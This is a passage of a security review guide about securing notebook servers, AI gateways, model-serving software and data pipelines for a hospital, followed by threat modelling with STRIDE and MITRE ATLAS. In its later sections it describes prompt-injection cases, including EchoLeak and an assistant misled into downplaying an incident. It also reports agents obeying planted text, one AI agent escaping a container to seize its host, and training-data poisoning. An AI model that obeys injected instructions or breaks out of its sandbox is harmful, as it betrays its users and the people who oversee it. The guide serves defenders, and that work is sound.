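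The finding about documents is weaker than it may sound, because the researchers were studying bugs in general and did not search every notebook for passwords or malicious code. The owners of popular public projects also have good reason to remove passwords before publishing, while a hospital's private notebooks may never have been checked for them. Opening a stranger's notebook can also be unsafe. One of the reported flaws, CVE-2024-43805, let a malicious notebook attack the person who opened it in JupyterLab, Jupyter's newer interface. Jupyter is meant to block scripts in a notebook until the user has run the code or marked the file as trusted, so the fault was in the software, even though the attack arrived in a document.

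The count of security fixes is probably too low, because a keyword search misses any fix whose description doesn't mention security. Some of the changes made the software less strict. In one, JupyterHub's developers suppressed a warning about missing encryption on single-user servers. Jiang and colleagues regard such changes as a trade-off that makes notebooks easier to use on a personal computer but creates serious risks on a public server with the same settings.

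### Protecting the route to a shared notebook

The San Diego Supercomputer Center found that its users started notebooks with the default settings and took little care to keep the web addresses secret. The centre considers a notebook a "backdoor into the user's account", according to *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (Thomas, Kandes and colleagues, 2025). It first tried teaching users two safer ways to connect and then built a third, called Satellite.

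The options differ mainly in how they protect the traffic between the browser and the notebook. HTTPS encrypts this traffic and uses a certificate, a file that lets the browser check that it has reached the right server. An SSH tunnel is an encrypted channel that the user sets up from their own computer.

| How the user connects | What remains exposed or difficult |
| --- | --- |
| Plain HTTP, the default | Anyone who can listen to the traffic can steal the address and password |
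| HTTPS with a certificate the user made | An impostor can pose as the notebook and collect the password, because the browser has no way to verify the certificate |
| SSH tunnel | The traffic is well protected, but users have to configure the tunnel, and some firewalls cut it after a minute or two of inactivity |
| Satellite | Traffic is unencrypted between Satellite and the notebook, on the centre's internal network |

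Satellite is a proxy, a server that passes messages between the browser and the notebook. The user runs one script, which gets a new web address from Satellite and puts a job in the supercomputer's queue. When the job starts, it sends Satellite the notebook's location, and Satellite connects the address to the notebook. The user's browser already trusts Satellite's certificate. The address stops working after a set period, which can't exceed the maximum run time for a job.

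The centre added some protections against misuse. Satellite accepts requests to set up an address only from inside the cluster, and it forwards traffic only to machines there. Each notebook has its own address, so the browser keeps each notebook's login data separate. Thomas and colleagues also recommend a domain name that clearly marks the pages as user content, since a criminal could otherwise use the service to host a fake login page under the institution's name.

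Satellite has been running since autumn 2020, and more than 60 people used it in a summer course that year. Thomas and colleagues report that users generally find it easy, but they don't say how many stopped using plain HTTP, so its effect on security is unknown. They accept that part of the connection is unencrypted because the same internal network already carries users' home directories without encryption. A hospital whose network also serves office computers and medical devices would have less reason to accept this. Satellite protects only the connection to the notebook, so a thief with the address and password could still do everything the user can.

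### What JupyterHub adds

JupyterHub is a program that gives each member of a group a separate notebook server. Every connection goes to a proxy, a central hub checks the login, and a spawner starts a server for that user. Individual servers then need to accept connections only from the hub's machine. Minnesota runs the notebooks as scheduled jobs on its computing cluster and connected its hub to the institute's central login, which offers a second check besides the password. With a central login, an institution can also close one account to shut out someone who has left.

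The San Diego centre's policy did not allow JupyterHub on its login nodes, the shared machines through which users enter the supercomputer. The hub would have run there as root with access to thousands of users' files, so an intruder who took it over could have reached all those files. Putting the hub on a separate machine would reduce this danger, but the hub would still be an especially valuable target.

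JupyterHub's *Security Overview* describes JupyterHub as designed for modestly sized groups of "semi-trusted" users. The program does not guarantee that users are protected from each other unless each has a separate subdomain, which is their own web address under the hub's. Without separate subdomains, the browser treats all the users' servers as one website and drops many of its usual barriers between them. Administrators must also stop users from changing the software that runs their server, although users can safely install packages for their kernels.

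Traffic between the hub, the proxy and the notebooks is unencrypted by default. An administrator can turn encryption on, but that setting doesn't yet cover the connection to the kernel, so another user might be able to read that traffic. The hospital group in the earlier example could reasonably consider its few data scientists and doctoral students semi-trusted, but a university that offers notebooks to every student would need the stronger settings.

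### The attacks on marimo

The marimo flaw of spring 2026 let strangers open a terminal even when the owner had turned on the login, according to OSV's *PYSEC 2026 407* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) gives 0.20.4 as the last affected version, but marimo's *Security Release CWE 306 Remote Code Execution via Terminal WebSocket Authentication Bypass* gives 0.22.5. An owner running 0.22.5 could have read Sysdig's report and wrongly concluded that the server was safe. Both reports recommend version 0.23.0.

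Sysdig recorded the first attacks on its decoy servers, which held fake cloud keys. The first intruder arrived 9 hours and 41 minutes after marimo's announcement and opened the file containing the keys on the third visit. The theft took about 13 minutes from the first connection; Sysdig's figure of under three minutes covers only the third visit. Another 125 addresses probed the decoys during the first 12 hours without using the flaw.

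These times are for attacks on Sysdig's decoys, which it set up only after the announcement, so attacks on real servers may have begun earlier. The flaw didn't have a CVE number yet, so a scanner that relies on those numbers would have missed it.

More intruders followed. In *CVE-2026-39987 update*, Clark (2026) counts 662 attack events from 11 addresses between 11 and 14 April. One intruder tried more than 15 ways to make the server connect to an outside machine. When these failed, the intruder took a database password from the server's settings and logged in to a decoy database. Another used a stored password to read through a Redis server. A third downloaded malware from a Hugging Face page whose name resembled that of a popular programming tool.

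In September, Sysdig described an intruder who had moved from a marimo server to a gateway machine in eight seconds. Administrators log in through a gateway to reach other machines on a network, which makes it a good starting point for lateral movement. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE* that the intruder had found cloud keys in the server's settings and in a Redis database that the application used. One of these keys could open the owner's vault of passwords and other secrets on Amazon's cloud, and the vault contained a key to the gateway.

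The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026) reports that the connection to marimo began at 18:57:22, a script had the cloud key four seconds later, and the gateway accepted the login at 18:57:30. But the intruder had first connected at 12:52 that day. According to Mascellino, the intruder spent about four hours writing and correcting the scripts, and typed more than 850 commands in a session of about nine hours.

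Sysdig found no sign that this intruder used AI. Sysdig had hidden an instruction in a file on the server that made AI agents reveal themselves, and every agent it had studied attacking this flaw had obeyed. This intruder looked at the file twice and ignored the instruction. The hidden instruction suggests that the server was a decoy. If so, the intrusion shows what a skilled person can do, but it isn't evidence that a real organisation lost anything.

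*Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, argues that familiar defences can stop even the fastest attacks and rejects the claim that only AI can. Worms spread automatically long before attackers had AI agents. The marimo case supports the paper's argument. No security team can read an alert and respond within eight seconds, but the script would have failed at any speed if the cloud key had not given access to the gateway's key. The owner also had hours to notice the intruder preparing the script.

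### What a stored key can open

Security advisers often recommend moving passwords out of ordinary files and into a vault, but a vault gives little protection if the notebook's account can read everything in it. In the September intrusion, the gateway key was already in a vault, but the notebook server held another key that could open the vault. The same thing happened in the 10 May intrusion that Clark described, where the attacker found two cloud keys on the server and used them to fetch a gateway key.

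Removing every key from the server is rarely practical, because researchers' code needs some way to fetch data. Any code running under a researcher's account can use those keys, including an intruder's. The owner can limit the damage by restricting what each key opens and how long it works. Mascellino reports that Sysdig recommends setting the vault's permissions so that a notebook's credentials can't read a gateway key.

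The hospital's notebook server needs to read scans from the dataset store. If its key allows only that and expires every day, a thief could copy the scans but not use the key against other systems. A key that could also write to the model registry or open the image archive would let the thief do far more harm.

After a possible break-in, the owner also has to replace every key that was on the server. Installing a fixed version of marimo removes the vulnerability but doesn't disable keys that someone has already stolen.

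### The reviewer's checks

The reviewer should both read the server's settings and test the server while it is running, using test accounts so that the checks don't expose anyone's data. Each check should leave evidence that another person can examine later.

| Check | What the reviewer does | Evidence to keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listening address | Lists the addresses and ports on which the server accepts connections, and tries them from other machines | The dated settings and the result from each machine |
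| Login | Tries the notebook, the file browser, the terminal and every other connection without logging in | A refusal for each one |
| Encryption | Opens the server in a browser and traces the traffic as far as the kernel | A valid certificate, and a drawing that marks any unencrypted stretch |
| Separation of users | Logs in as one test user and tries to open another's files and notebook | The failed attempts, and the account under which each kernel runs |
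| Extensions | Lists every add-on and tests those that accept connections | Names, versions and owners, and the results of the tests |
| Stored secrets | Searches settings, notebooks and saved results for keys, and finds out what each one opens | The location, permissions and expiry date of each key |
| Idle shutdown | Leaves a test notebook unused for longer than the limit | A log entry showing that it stopped |
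| Logs | Runs a harmless command and looks for a record of it | The record, stored where notebook users can't change it |
| Outbound access | Tries from a notebook to reach a destination that isn't on the approved list | The blocked attempt, and a reason for each approved destination |

Extensions need their own test because some open another way into the server, which a test of Jupyter's login page alone would miss. For example, Datalayer documents a program that lets AI assistants work with Jupyter. If the owner turns off the program's own login, anyone who can connect to it can run code on the kernel without logging in.

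A container normally keeps a program separate from the rest of the machine, but a notebook server inside one can still put the machine at risk. Sysdig observed an AI agent break out of a container running a marimo server. The container had access to the controls for creating other containers, and the agent used them to take over the host machine. The reviewer should therefore check what the container can control as well as whether the notebook is inside one.

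Logs kept on the notebook server are weak evidence after a break-in because an intruder with enough privileges can alter them. A copy on another machine is safer, but the logs may still record only that somebody connected, not what they ran. In the intrusion of 10 May, the attacker sent 12 requests to the cloud service through 11 different addresses in 22 seconds, so an alarm that counts requests per address could easily have missed them. It would be more useful to watch for suspicious actions, such as a notebook's account requesting a gateway key it has never used before.

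Outbound access is harder to restrict because researchers regularly download libraries and models. Approving a whole site is risky if anyone can publish on it, as the malware on Hugging Face shows. An internal store of checked packages and models would remove much of the need for direct downloads. The reviewer should also test whether the server can look up any internet domain name, because firewalls that block other outgoing traffic often allow these lookups. One of the April intruders used such a lookup to signal that an attack had worked.

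An idle limit shortens how long a forgotten server stays open. It has to account for whether the kernel is still working, or it will stop a long computation whenever the researcher closes the browser. People who lose a night's work that way will probably look for a server without the limit.

### If researchers go elsewhere

Strict settings can make an institution less safe if researchers respond by starting their own servers. Thomas and colleagues found that when they asked users to take extra steps, many did "the easy insecure thing they've always done". Milligan reports that users were routinely willing to accept slower local computers or pay for outside cloud services to get more flexibility. Sysdig observes that research teams often install notebook tools without the usual security review.

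This evidence comes from people who run such services or investigate attacks, and none of them measured how many users leave after a rule takes effect. Still, two supercomputer centres had the same problem, and both responded by making the managed service easier to use. In San Diego, a single script replaced setting up a certificate or a tunnel. In Minnesota, users choose from a short menu of job types and log in with an account they already have.

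Some protections, such as a trusted certificate, a central login and keys with narrow permissions, take researchers almost no effort, so the institution can require them from the first day. Restrictions on packages and outbound access interfere more with daily work, so the reviewer should ask researchers what they need before the rules take effect. The reviewer should also offer a quick way to request exceptions, because researchers who wait two weeks for approval of a blocked download have a strong incentive to use a private laptop.

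The doctoral student in the hospital example started a second notebook server because the main one was busy. A ban would not solve that problem, and the next server might be on a machine that the reviewers can't search. The hospital could instead provide more computing capacity through a managed service, move the student's notebooks there and then shut down the second server.

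## Where are serving software and data pipelines weak?

Serving software and data pipelines are weakest at their trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass between parts of a system that warrant different levels of trust. One authorisation boundary can enclose many trust boundaries, so an official may approve a system as a single unit even though the data and requests passing between some of its parts warrant little trust.

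### Following a request and a dataset

The hospital group's imaging model needs only one serving machine, but a language model for the whole hospital usually needs more infrastructure. When a doctor asks it to summarise a letter, the request first goes to an AI gateway, a program that checks the doctor's key and passes the request to a suitable model. (This is unrelated to the gateway machines through which administrators log in to a network.) LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, can forward requests to more than 100 outside providers, and it holds a key for each provider that the hospital uses.

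If the hospital runs the model itself, the gateway passes the request to serving software such as vLLM. A very large model doesn't fit on one graphics processor, so vLLM divides the work among worker processes, which each do part of the calculation and exchange intermediate results. The workers often run inside containers that share a machine's graphics processors. The answer returns by the same route, and any of these programs may copy the letter into a log.

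A dataset takes the slower route to the serving machine, through the pipeline, the training job and the registry. A program called a job scheduler starts each step in the right order.

| Handover | The two sides of the trust boundary | What to check there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User to gateway | Any device on the network, and a program that holds valuable keys | Whose key it is, and what that person may do |
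| Gateway to serving software | A program that checks users, and one that may assume somebody has | Whether the request really came through the gateway |
| Serving software to workers | A server that users can contact, and programs built to trust each other | Whether anything else can contact the workers |
| Worker to graphics processor | One container, and a machine that other containers share | What the container can control on that machine |
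| Any program to the logs | Staff who may read the letter, and technicians who may not | Whether the log contains patient data |
| Source to pipeline | Another department or a supplier, and the dataset store | Each file's origin, format and hash |
| Scheduler to job | Anyone who can define a job, and the accounts that the job uses | Whether that person may run code there |
| Training job to registry | One project, and everyone who loads models from the registry | Which models the job may replace |
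| Registry to serving machine | Everyone who can write to the registry, and the machine that answers doctors | The model's format and hash |

### Logins that cover only part of a server

The owner of a vLLM server can set an API key, a secret that programs have to send with their requests. But according to vLLM's *Security* documentation, the server checks the key only at addresses that begin with /v1, /v2, /inference or /cohere. At other addresses on the same server, someone without the key can get answers from the model, pause it or, in some configurations, change its weights.

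The coverage also changes between releases. The September 2026 version of vLLM's *Security* lists only three of those four address prefixes. It also lists one address both as protected by the key and as a way to bypass it. A reviewer has to test the server to find out which is correct.

LiteLLM had a similar gap. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, a report from the cloud security company Wiz, found that the gateway used a separate login check for models' connection to outside tools. When a key failed this check, LiteLLM let the request through in case the key belonged to another service. Its developers fixed the flaw in version 1.84.0 in April 2026, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*, and Wiz saw attackers exploit the flaw against decoys on 7 July.

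To find parts of the server that don't require a key, the reviewer lists every address and port the running server offers and sends each one a request without a key. It is best to do this on a test copy, since some of the requests would stop the service. The test needs repeating after every upgrade.

vLLM's developers recommend placing a reverse proxy in front of the server, a program that passes on requests only for approved addresses. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* gives the same advice for another serving program, and Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication* describes an API key as only "basic protection". A proxy is useless if people can go around it, so the reviewer should also try to contact the serving software directly from an office computer. vLLM has an optional second channel for requests, on its own port, with no login or encryption at all.

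### Keys that nobody changed

The master key to a LiteLLM gateway gives its holder administrator rights. Shriki and a colleague examined 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 9.6% (about 295) accepted the default master key or required no key. Older versions of LiteLLM treated every visitor as an administrator if the owner had not set up a login.

An administrator could also add Python filters, which the gateway ran as root. In versions before 1.82.0 (released in February 2026), an attacker could therefore execute code remotely using only the default key if it had not been changed.

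Some of the 295 may have been decoys, as in the Ollama scans, and the count excludes servers behind a firewall. Owners who trust a firewall to keep strangers out may be less careful about the key, so the share could be higher inside institutions, but nobody seems to have measured it.

Bifrost, another gateway, had the same kind of problem as LiteLLM. The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026) describes a flaw that let strangers run commands if the owner had switched off the management login.

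A reviewer can look up the default keys in a product's instructions and try them from another machine, which takes a few minutes. Asking how many people know the master key also helps. Microsoft (2026) recommends giving each team its own key with a spending limit, so that a stolen key does less damage and the owner can cancel it without interrupting everyone else.

### Servers that fetch what a stranger asks for

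A server inside a network can usually reach machines that an outsider can't. If the server opens any web address a user supplies, an outsider can use it to send requests to those machines. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. On a rented cloud machine, the usual target is the metadata service, an internal address where the machine gets information about itself, often including temporary keys to the owner's cloud account.

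The model registry MLflow had a flaw, CVE-2026-64849, with a CVSS score of 9.3. When something in the registry changes, MLflow can notify another program by sending a message to an address that a user has chosen. By default, anyone who could reach the server could test this function without logging in and see the reply from that address.

MLflow checked the original address but followed redirects without checking where they led, as MITRE's *MLflow* (2026) explains. Attackers used the flaw to collect cloud keys from metadata services, according to SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*.

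MLflow's developers had already dealt with a flaw in the same function. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, describes versions before 3.9.0 in which MLflow didn't check the address at all, though an attacker had to be logged in. The developers added a protection in version 3.10.0, attackers got around it, and version 3.15.0 blocked the bypass. A supplier's statement that a release fixes such a problem is therefore worth testing.

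Cyber Daily reports that the second flaw became public on 2 August 2026 but received its CVE number only on 17 August. Scanners that rely on CVE numbers would have missed it for those 15 days. Attacks began within hours of the number's release.

To check for the weakness, the reviewer sets up a harmless page that the server should not be able to reach and asks the server to open it, first directly and then through a redirect from a permitted address. A firewall rule that blocks the server's access to the metadata service and unrelated internal machines limits the damage even if the software fails the test. vLLM needs the same test and firewall rule when it accepts image URLs, and the system's owner can also restrict it to listed sites and turn off redirects.

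The hospital group's registry runs in the hospital's own laboratory, where there may be no metadata service to attack. Connecting the registry to the image archive would create another target, because a student who can open the registry but not the archive might be able to send requests to the archive through a flawed version of MLflow.

### Features that run users' code

Langflow lets people build AI applications by joining blocks on a screen, including blocks they write themselves in Python. A function on the server checks this code. CVE-2026-0768 let anyone who could reach the server use this function to run code as root without logging in. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the flaw to Langflow's failure to validate submitted text before using it to run Python.

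The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' discoveries to software makers, reported the flaw in July 2025 and asked about it twice in the following months. In January 2026 it published the flaw as a zero-day, and the only protection it could suggest was to restrict who could use the product.

Attackers began exploiting the flaw later in the year. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* reports that the security company VulnCheck recorded more than 360 attempts on its decoys, many of them aimed at finding stored keys. Before 2026, VulnCheck knew of one Langflow flaw that attackers had exploited; during 2026 it counted 11 more. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-0770 (GCVE-0-2026-0770)* (2026) records that one of these was in the same code-checking function.

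A job scheduler, like a notebook server, has to run code, so its login is especially important. In August 2026 Microsoft described an attack on a server running Kestra, a scheduler for data pipelines. Microsoft believes the attackers got past the login through a known flaw and then defined a job of their own. Kestra's container could control the machine's other containers, so the attackers could also read those containers' settings, including any passwords in them.

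The reviewer needs to know who can define a job or a block, which account runs it, and which keys that account can use. One test is to log in with an account meant only for viewing results and try to run a harmless command. The owner should turn the feature off if it isn't needed. Otherwise, the server should follow the same rules as a notebook server, including keys with limited permissions and restricted outbound access.

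### Workers that trust the whole network

vLLM's developers warn that traffic between the machines in a vLLM installation is insecure by default. Much of it goes through PyTorch, which omits permission checks there for the sake of speed, doesn't encrypt the messages and accepts connections from anywhere. Even a vLLM server on a single machine may open one of these internal ports to the whole network. An owner who thinks of the server as having one port, with a key on it, can easily miss the others.

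LMCache speeds up vLLM by storing intermediate results, which several workers can share through a separate cache server in one mode. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that this server requires no login and unpacks some messages with pickle, the format that can also carry code in model files. An attacker can therefore run code on the server by sending it one message. In the project's official containers, that code runs as root.

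The flaw, CVE-2026-105192, has been in LMCache since version 0.3.9, released in October 2025. There was no fixed version when the security company JFrog disclosed it on 7 October 2026. By default, the cache server accepts connections only from its own machine, so outsiders would pose little risk. But the project's official example for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines, opens the server to every network the machine is on, and anyone who copies the example gets this dangerous setting.

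Ray, a program that spreads work over a group of machines, has a similar design. According to vLLM's documentation, under Ray's security model anyone who can connect to the group may run code on any machine in it. vLLM can use Ray to manage its workers, and in one arrangement it copies nearly all the main server's settings to every worker, including any cloud keys among them. An intruder on the least protected worker might then obtain the main server's keys. The owner can list settings that vLLM should not copy.

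Workers belong on a separate network that nobody else uses. To test this, the reviewer tries to connect to every port on every worker from an ordinary office computer while a model is running, because some ports open only then. No port should respond. JFrog points out that a firewall reduces the danger from the LMCache flaw but doesn't remove it, because any machine the firewall admits can run code on the cache server.

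### Shared caches and graphics processors

A server that works as intended can also let one user learn about another's requests. vLLM reuses earlier calculations when two requests begin with the same text, so the second gets a faster response. Because of this vulnerability, CVE-2025-46570, someone who shares the server can guess the beginning of another user's request and check the guess by measuring the response time. vLLM's documentation cites research in which this worked almost perfectly with beginnings of only eight tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

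Another shared cache can cause harm without any attacker. A program can attach an identifier to an image it sends to vLLM, which then recognises the image by that identifier instead of by its contents. If two hospital programs both number their images from 1, the second may receive an answer based on the first program's patient. Owners can reduce both problems by adding a secret value to each user's requests and generating random identifiers. But vLLM's developers say that only running a separate server for each group isolates the groups from each other.

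Containers on one machine often share graphics processors through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, part of which runs on the host machine with full privileges. In July 2025 NVIDIA fixed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, in version 1.17.8. The privileged part of the toolkit accepted certain settings from the container, so a malicious container could make it run code on the host. An intruder could then reach the models and data of everyone else using the machine.

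As with MLflow, an earlier NVIDIA fix was incomplete. The company fixed a different escape route in September 2024 and had to release a second fix in February 2025 (CVE-2025-23359).

A scan of the containers can miss this weakness because the toolkit is installed on the host. The reviewer should check the toolkit's version there and find out who may start containers on the machine and where the containers' contents come from. If the hospital lets visiting researchers run their own containers, keeping patients' scans on another machine would be safer.

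### Familiar flaws, with more at stake

Most of these mistakes, such as missing logins, default passwords and servers that fetch any address, were common in web applications long before current AI software. An experienced web tester could therefore find most of them without knowing how a model works. AI software differs mainly in what an attacker gains and how quickly it changes.

A gateway collects valuable keys in one place. In the LiteLLM break-in that Microsoft investigated, the attackers read the gateway's settings, found its database password and used it to get more keys from the database. Microsoft advises institutions to protect a gateway as strictly as their most sensitive store of secrets.

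The owner also has to make repairs in the right order. At another organisation, attackers altered RAGFlow, a program that lets language models search documents, so that it sent them every provider key that users entered. If the owner had replaced the stolen keys before rebuilding the server, the attackers would have received the new ones too.

Expensive hardware also attracts attackers, though the evidence is mixed. Attackers installed cryptocurrency-mining software in both the LiteLLM and Kestra cases, but Microsoft's findings suggest that it ran on the ordinary processors. Graphics processors may matter more to attackers who want to use a language model at the owner's expense.

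Much of the software is also young, and its developers add features quickly. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* names several AI tools that come without a login, including Flowise, Langflow and the database ChromaDB. Wiz also found that attackers often study fixes in the public source code and exploit a flaw before it has a CVE number.

Wiz's decoys recorded one kind of attack that does depend on the model. Attackers sent AI agents text that was apparently meant to make the agents run a command and contact an outside address. If an agent made contact, the attackers knew it would obey them. Wiz did not capture the prompts, so it inferred their content from the commands that followed. The attack required an agent with permission to run commands, but no flaw in the server. The reviewer should therefore list every tool that a model can operate and assume that anyone who can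 send the model text may try to use those tools.

### Poisoned updates

A careful owner can still install a harmful program if an attacker gets into the supplier's release process. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public repository of Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when preparing releases. Attackers had compromised Trivy and used it to obtain a token that let them publish as LiteLLM.

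The malware ran when someone installed the LiteLLM package. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* reports that it stole cloud keys, database passwords and the keys administrators use to log in to servers, and that the published package differed from LiteLLM's public source code. Reading that source code would therefore not have revealed the malware. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malware could spread through Kubernetes installations.

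The packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Dholakia and Jaff say in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted them by 16:00 UTC that day. LiteLLM had more than 95 million downloads a month, an average of about 88,000 every 40 minutes. Many of those would have been older versions, so this is not an estimate of the number of victims. Datadog Security Labs advises treating all credentials on any machine that installed either version as compromised.

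Three precautions limit this danger:

- **Pinned versions.** The owner writes down the exact version of every library, including those that other libraries need, and installs only these. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook notes that anyone who had pinned LiteLLM to 1.82.6 never received the malicious releases. LiteLLM's official container was safe for the same reason.
- **Hashes.** The installer refuses a file if its hash differs from the recorded one. A version number alone gives less protection, because PyPI used to let publishers add new files to old releases. Willison (2026) quotes PyPI's announcement in July that it now rejects such files once a release is 14 days old. PyPI knew of no attack that had used this route.
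- **A delay before updating.** The owner waits, for example, seven days before accepting a new release. This gives other people time to discover a problem, and even one day would have been enough in this case.

None of these measures can make a bad package safe. If the owner pins a malicious version and records its hash, the installer will install the same malware every time. Some attacks also go undetected for more than a week.

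Delaying an update is risky when the new release fixes a dangerous flaw. A seven-day wait would have left marimo users exposed for most of a week after the attacks began. A sensible rule is to delay routine updates but let a named person approve urgent fixes sooner, after comparing the package's hash with one that the makers publish elsewhere. Until the fix is installed, the owner can block access to the server.

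The hospital group can't yet apply these precautions to its serving container because the versions of three libraries are still unknown. Before connecting the system to the network, the group should rebuild the container from a complete list of packages with exact versions and hashes, and test that the model still produces the same outlines. An internal package store, as for the notebooks, would keep the next rebuild from depending on what is available on PyPI at the time.

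## How are the threats to the system worked out?

Reviewers build a threat model to work out which of the listed weak points lead to patients' scans. It describes who might attack the system, what could go wrong at each point in it, and how an attacker could get from one point to the next. The NSA wants a system's main developer to provide one, but an outside developer doesn't know the hospital's network, so the reviewers have to complete the threat model themselves.

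### From a drawing to a list of threats

The reviewers first draw a diagram of the data flows, in which each box is an item from the asset inventory. Each arrow shows what passes between two items, which side opens the connection and which key it uses. The arrows for updates, backups and logs are easy to forget.

They then mark the trust boundaries. The planned connection would add several to the hospital group's drawing. For example, any office computer might be able to send requests to the labelling server, which only laboratory machines can reach today.

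The next step is to name the likely attackers and what they want. Brumley, in a series for the security company Bugcrowd based on a Carnegie Mellon lecture, advises doing this before naming any attacks. *AI Threats*, a No Starch Press book chapter, lists criminals, scammers and government-backed groups seeking money, data, intelligence or strategic advantage. The hospital should add people who already have accounts, such as an employee curious about a neighbour's scans.

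AI systems also attract attackers with less familiar aims. Smith and Ingram point out that an attacker may want to slow the system down, flood its users with false alarms or make its answers less accurate. A review that covers only theft would miss these attacks.

The reviewers record where each attacker starts, such as the internet, an office computer or a radiologist's account. They shouldn't dismiss an attack just because it requires expertise, since AI agents can now supply that expertise, as they did against MONAI Label.

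The reviewers can now go through the boundaries and list what could go wrong at each. Many use STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft whose name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat:

| Kind of threat | What it means | Example in the hospital group's system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoofing | Posing as someone else | A thief logs in to the labelling server as a radiologist |
| Tampering | Changing data or programs without permission | Someone redraws the outlines in the dataset store |
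| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | The server keeps no record of who changed an outline |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong people | An intruder copies scans from the archive |
| Denial of service | Making the system unusable | A flood of requests stops the serving machine |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining permissions that the person shouldn't have | Someone allowed only to draw outlines runs code on the server |

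Applying the checklist to the nine handovers described earlier for serving software and data pipelines gives 54 questions, most of which have quick answers. The checklist is useful because it makes reviewers consider dull possibilities, such as a missing record, as well as the attacks they have read about.

STRIDE doesn't help reviewers judge who would carry out a threat, how likely it is or what it would lead to. It is also a weak guide to attacks that mislead a model through an input that anyone may send. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, give the example of an AI assistant that sorts security alerts and looks up background information. Without stealing a password or breaking into a server, an attacker plants instructions in a text that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant then plays down a serious incident. A reviewer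 could classify this attack as tampering, but would have to think of it first.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore suggest also listing what the system is supposed to achieve and asking how someone could make it fail. The hospital would then list accurate outlines among the things to protect, along with the scans and the passwords. They count a wrong answer as a successful attack only if a defined attacker had a feasible way to cause it, so that the security review doesn't include every mistake the model makes.

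### What MITRE ATLAS adds

MITRE ATLAS (2026) is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. It groups techniques by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage of the attack. Version 2026.07 has 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary intrusions, and the other two cover getting access to a model and preparing an attack on it.

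Each technique has a label for the kind of AI it concerns. Prompt injection, for instance, applies to generative AI and agents but not to predictive AI, so the hospital group can leave it out for a model that only outlines nodules. Each technique also has a maturity label, which MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines by the evidence behind it:

- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that the technique works in a research setting.
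- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Reviewers can use the catalogue to find threats they would not have thought of. On 31 July 2026, for example, MITRE added a technique in which an attacker alters the instructions or templates packaged with a language model, such as those in a GGUF file. Some programs use these to build each prompt. The attack doesn't change the weights or require a flaw in the loader, so a reviewer who checks only the weights and the loader would miss it.

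ATLAS also changes quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports a move to monthly releases and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one project. Lateral movement became a tactic only in October 2025. A threat model should therefore state which version of ATLAS it uses.

The maturity label "Realized" can rest on a single incident, and none of the labels gives a success rate. ATLAS covers ordinary intrusion only in outline, so reviewers also need ATT&CK. Its October 2026 release has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business networks, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). Neither catalogue records details of the hospital's own network, such as whether its labelling server holds a key to the archive.

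### Five threats to the model and its data

To poison training data, an attacker needs a way to change what the model learns from, such as write access to the dataset, a labelling account, or a public source from which the pipeline collects data. The attacker doesn't need access to the model itself. Smith and Ingram cite a 2023 experiment in which changing only the labels planted a backdoor. MITRE ATLAS rates training data poisoning as Realized, but rates poisoned models, a separate entry, only as Demonstrated. Attackers have evidently tampered with real training data, but there seems to be less evidence of how this affected models in use.

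Prompt injection requires only a way to put text where a language model will read it. The attacker can type the text into the system (direct injection) or leave it in a document, email or web page that the model later retrieves (indirect injection). The July 2026 version of ATLAS rates the direct form as Realized and the indirect form as Demonstrated. *Attack surfaces and the checkpoint flow* (Bahmad, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that Microsoft disclosed in June 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot send out the recipient's files and messages without the recipient clicking on anything. The weakness has no complete fix, because a language model processes trusted instructions and untrusted text as one stream. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* advises defenders to "assume prompt injection",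 which in practice means limiting what a misled model can do.

An attacker can steal a model in two ways. Someone with read access to the registry or the serving machine can copy the file. Someone who can only send requests can collect thousands of answers and train another model to imitate them. MITRE ATLAS rates both as Realized. Bahmad recommends limits on the number of requests and alarms for unusual patterns, but doesn't expect any single measure to stop imitation. The hospital's registry deserves attention first, since copying a file is much quicker than training an imitation.

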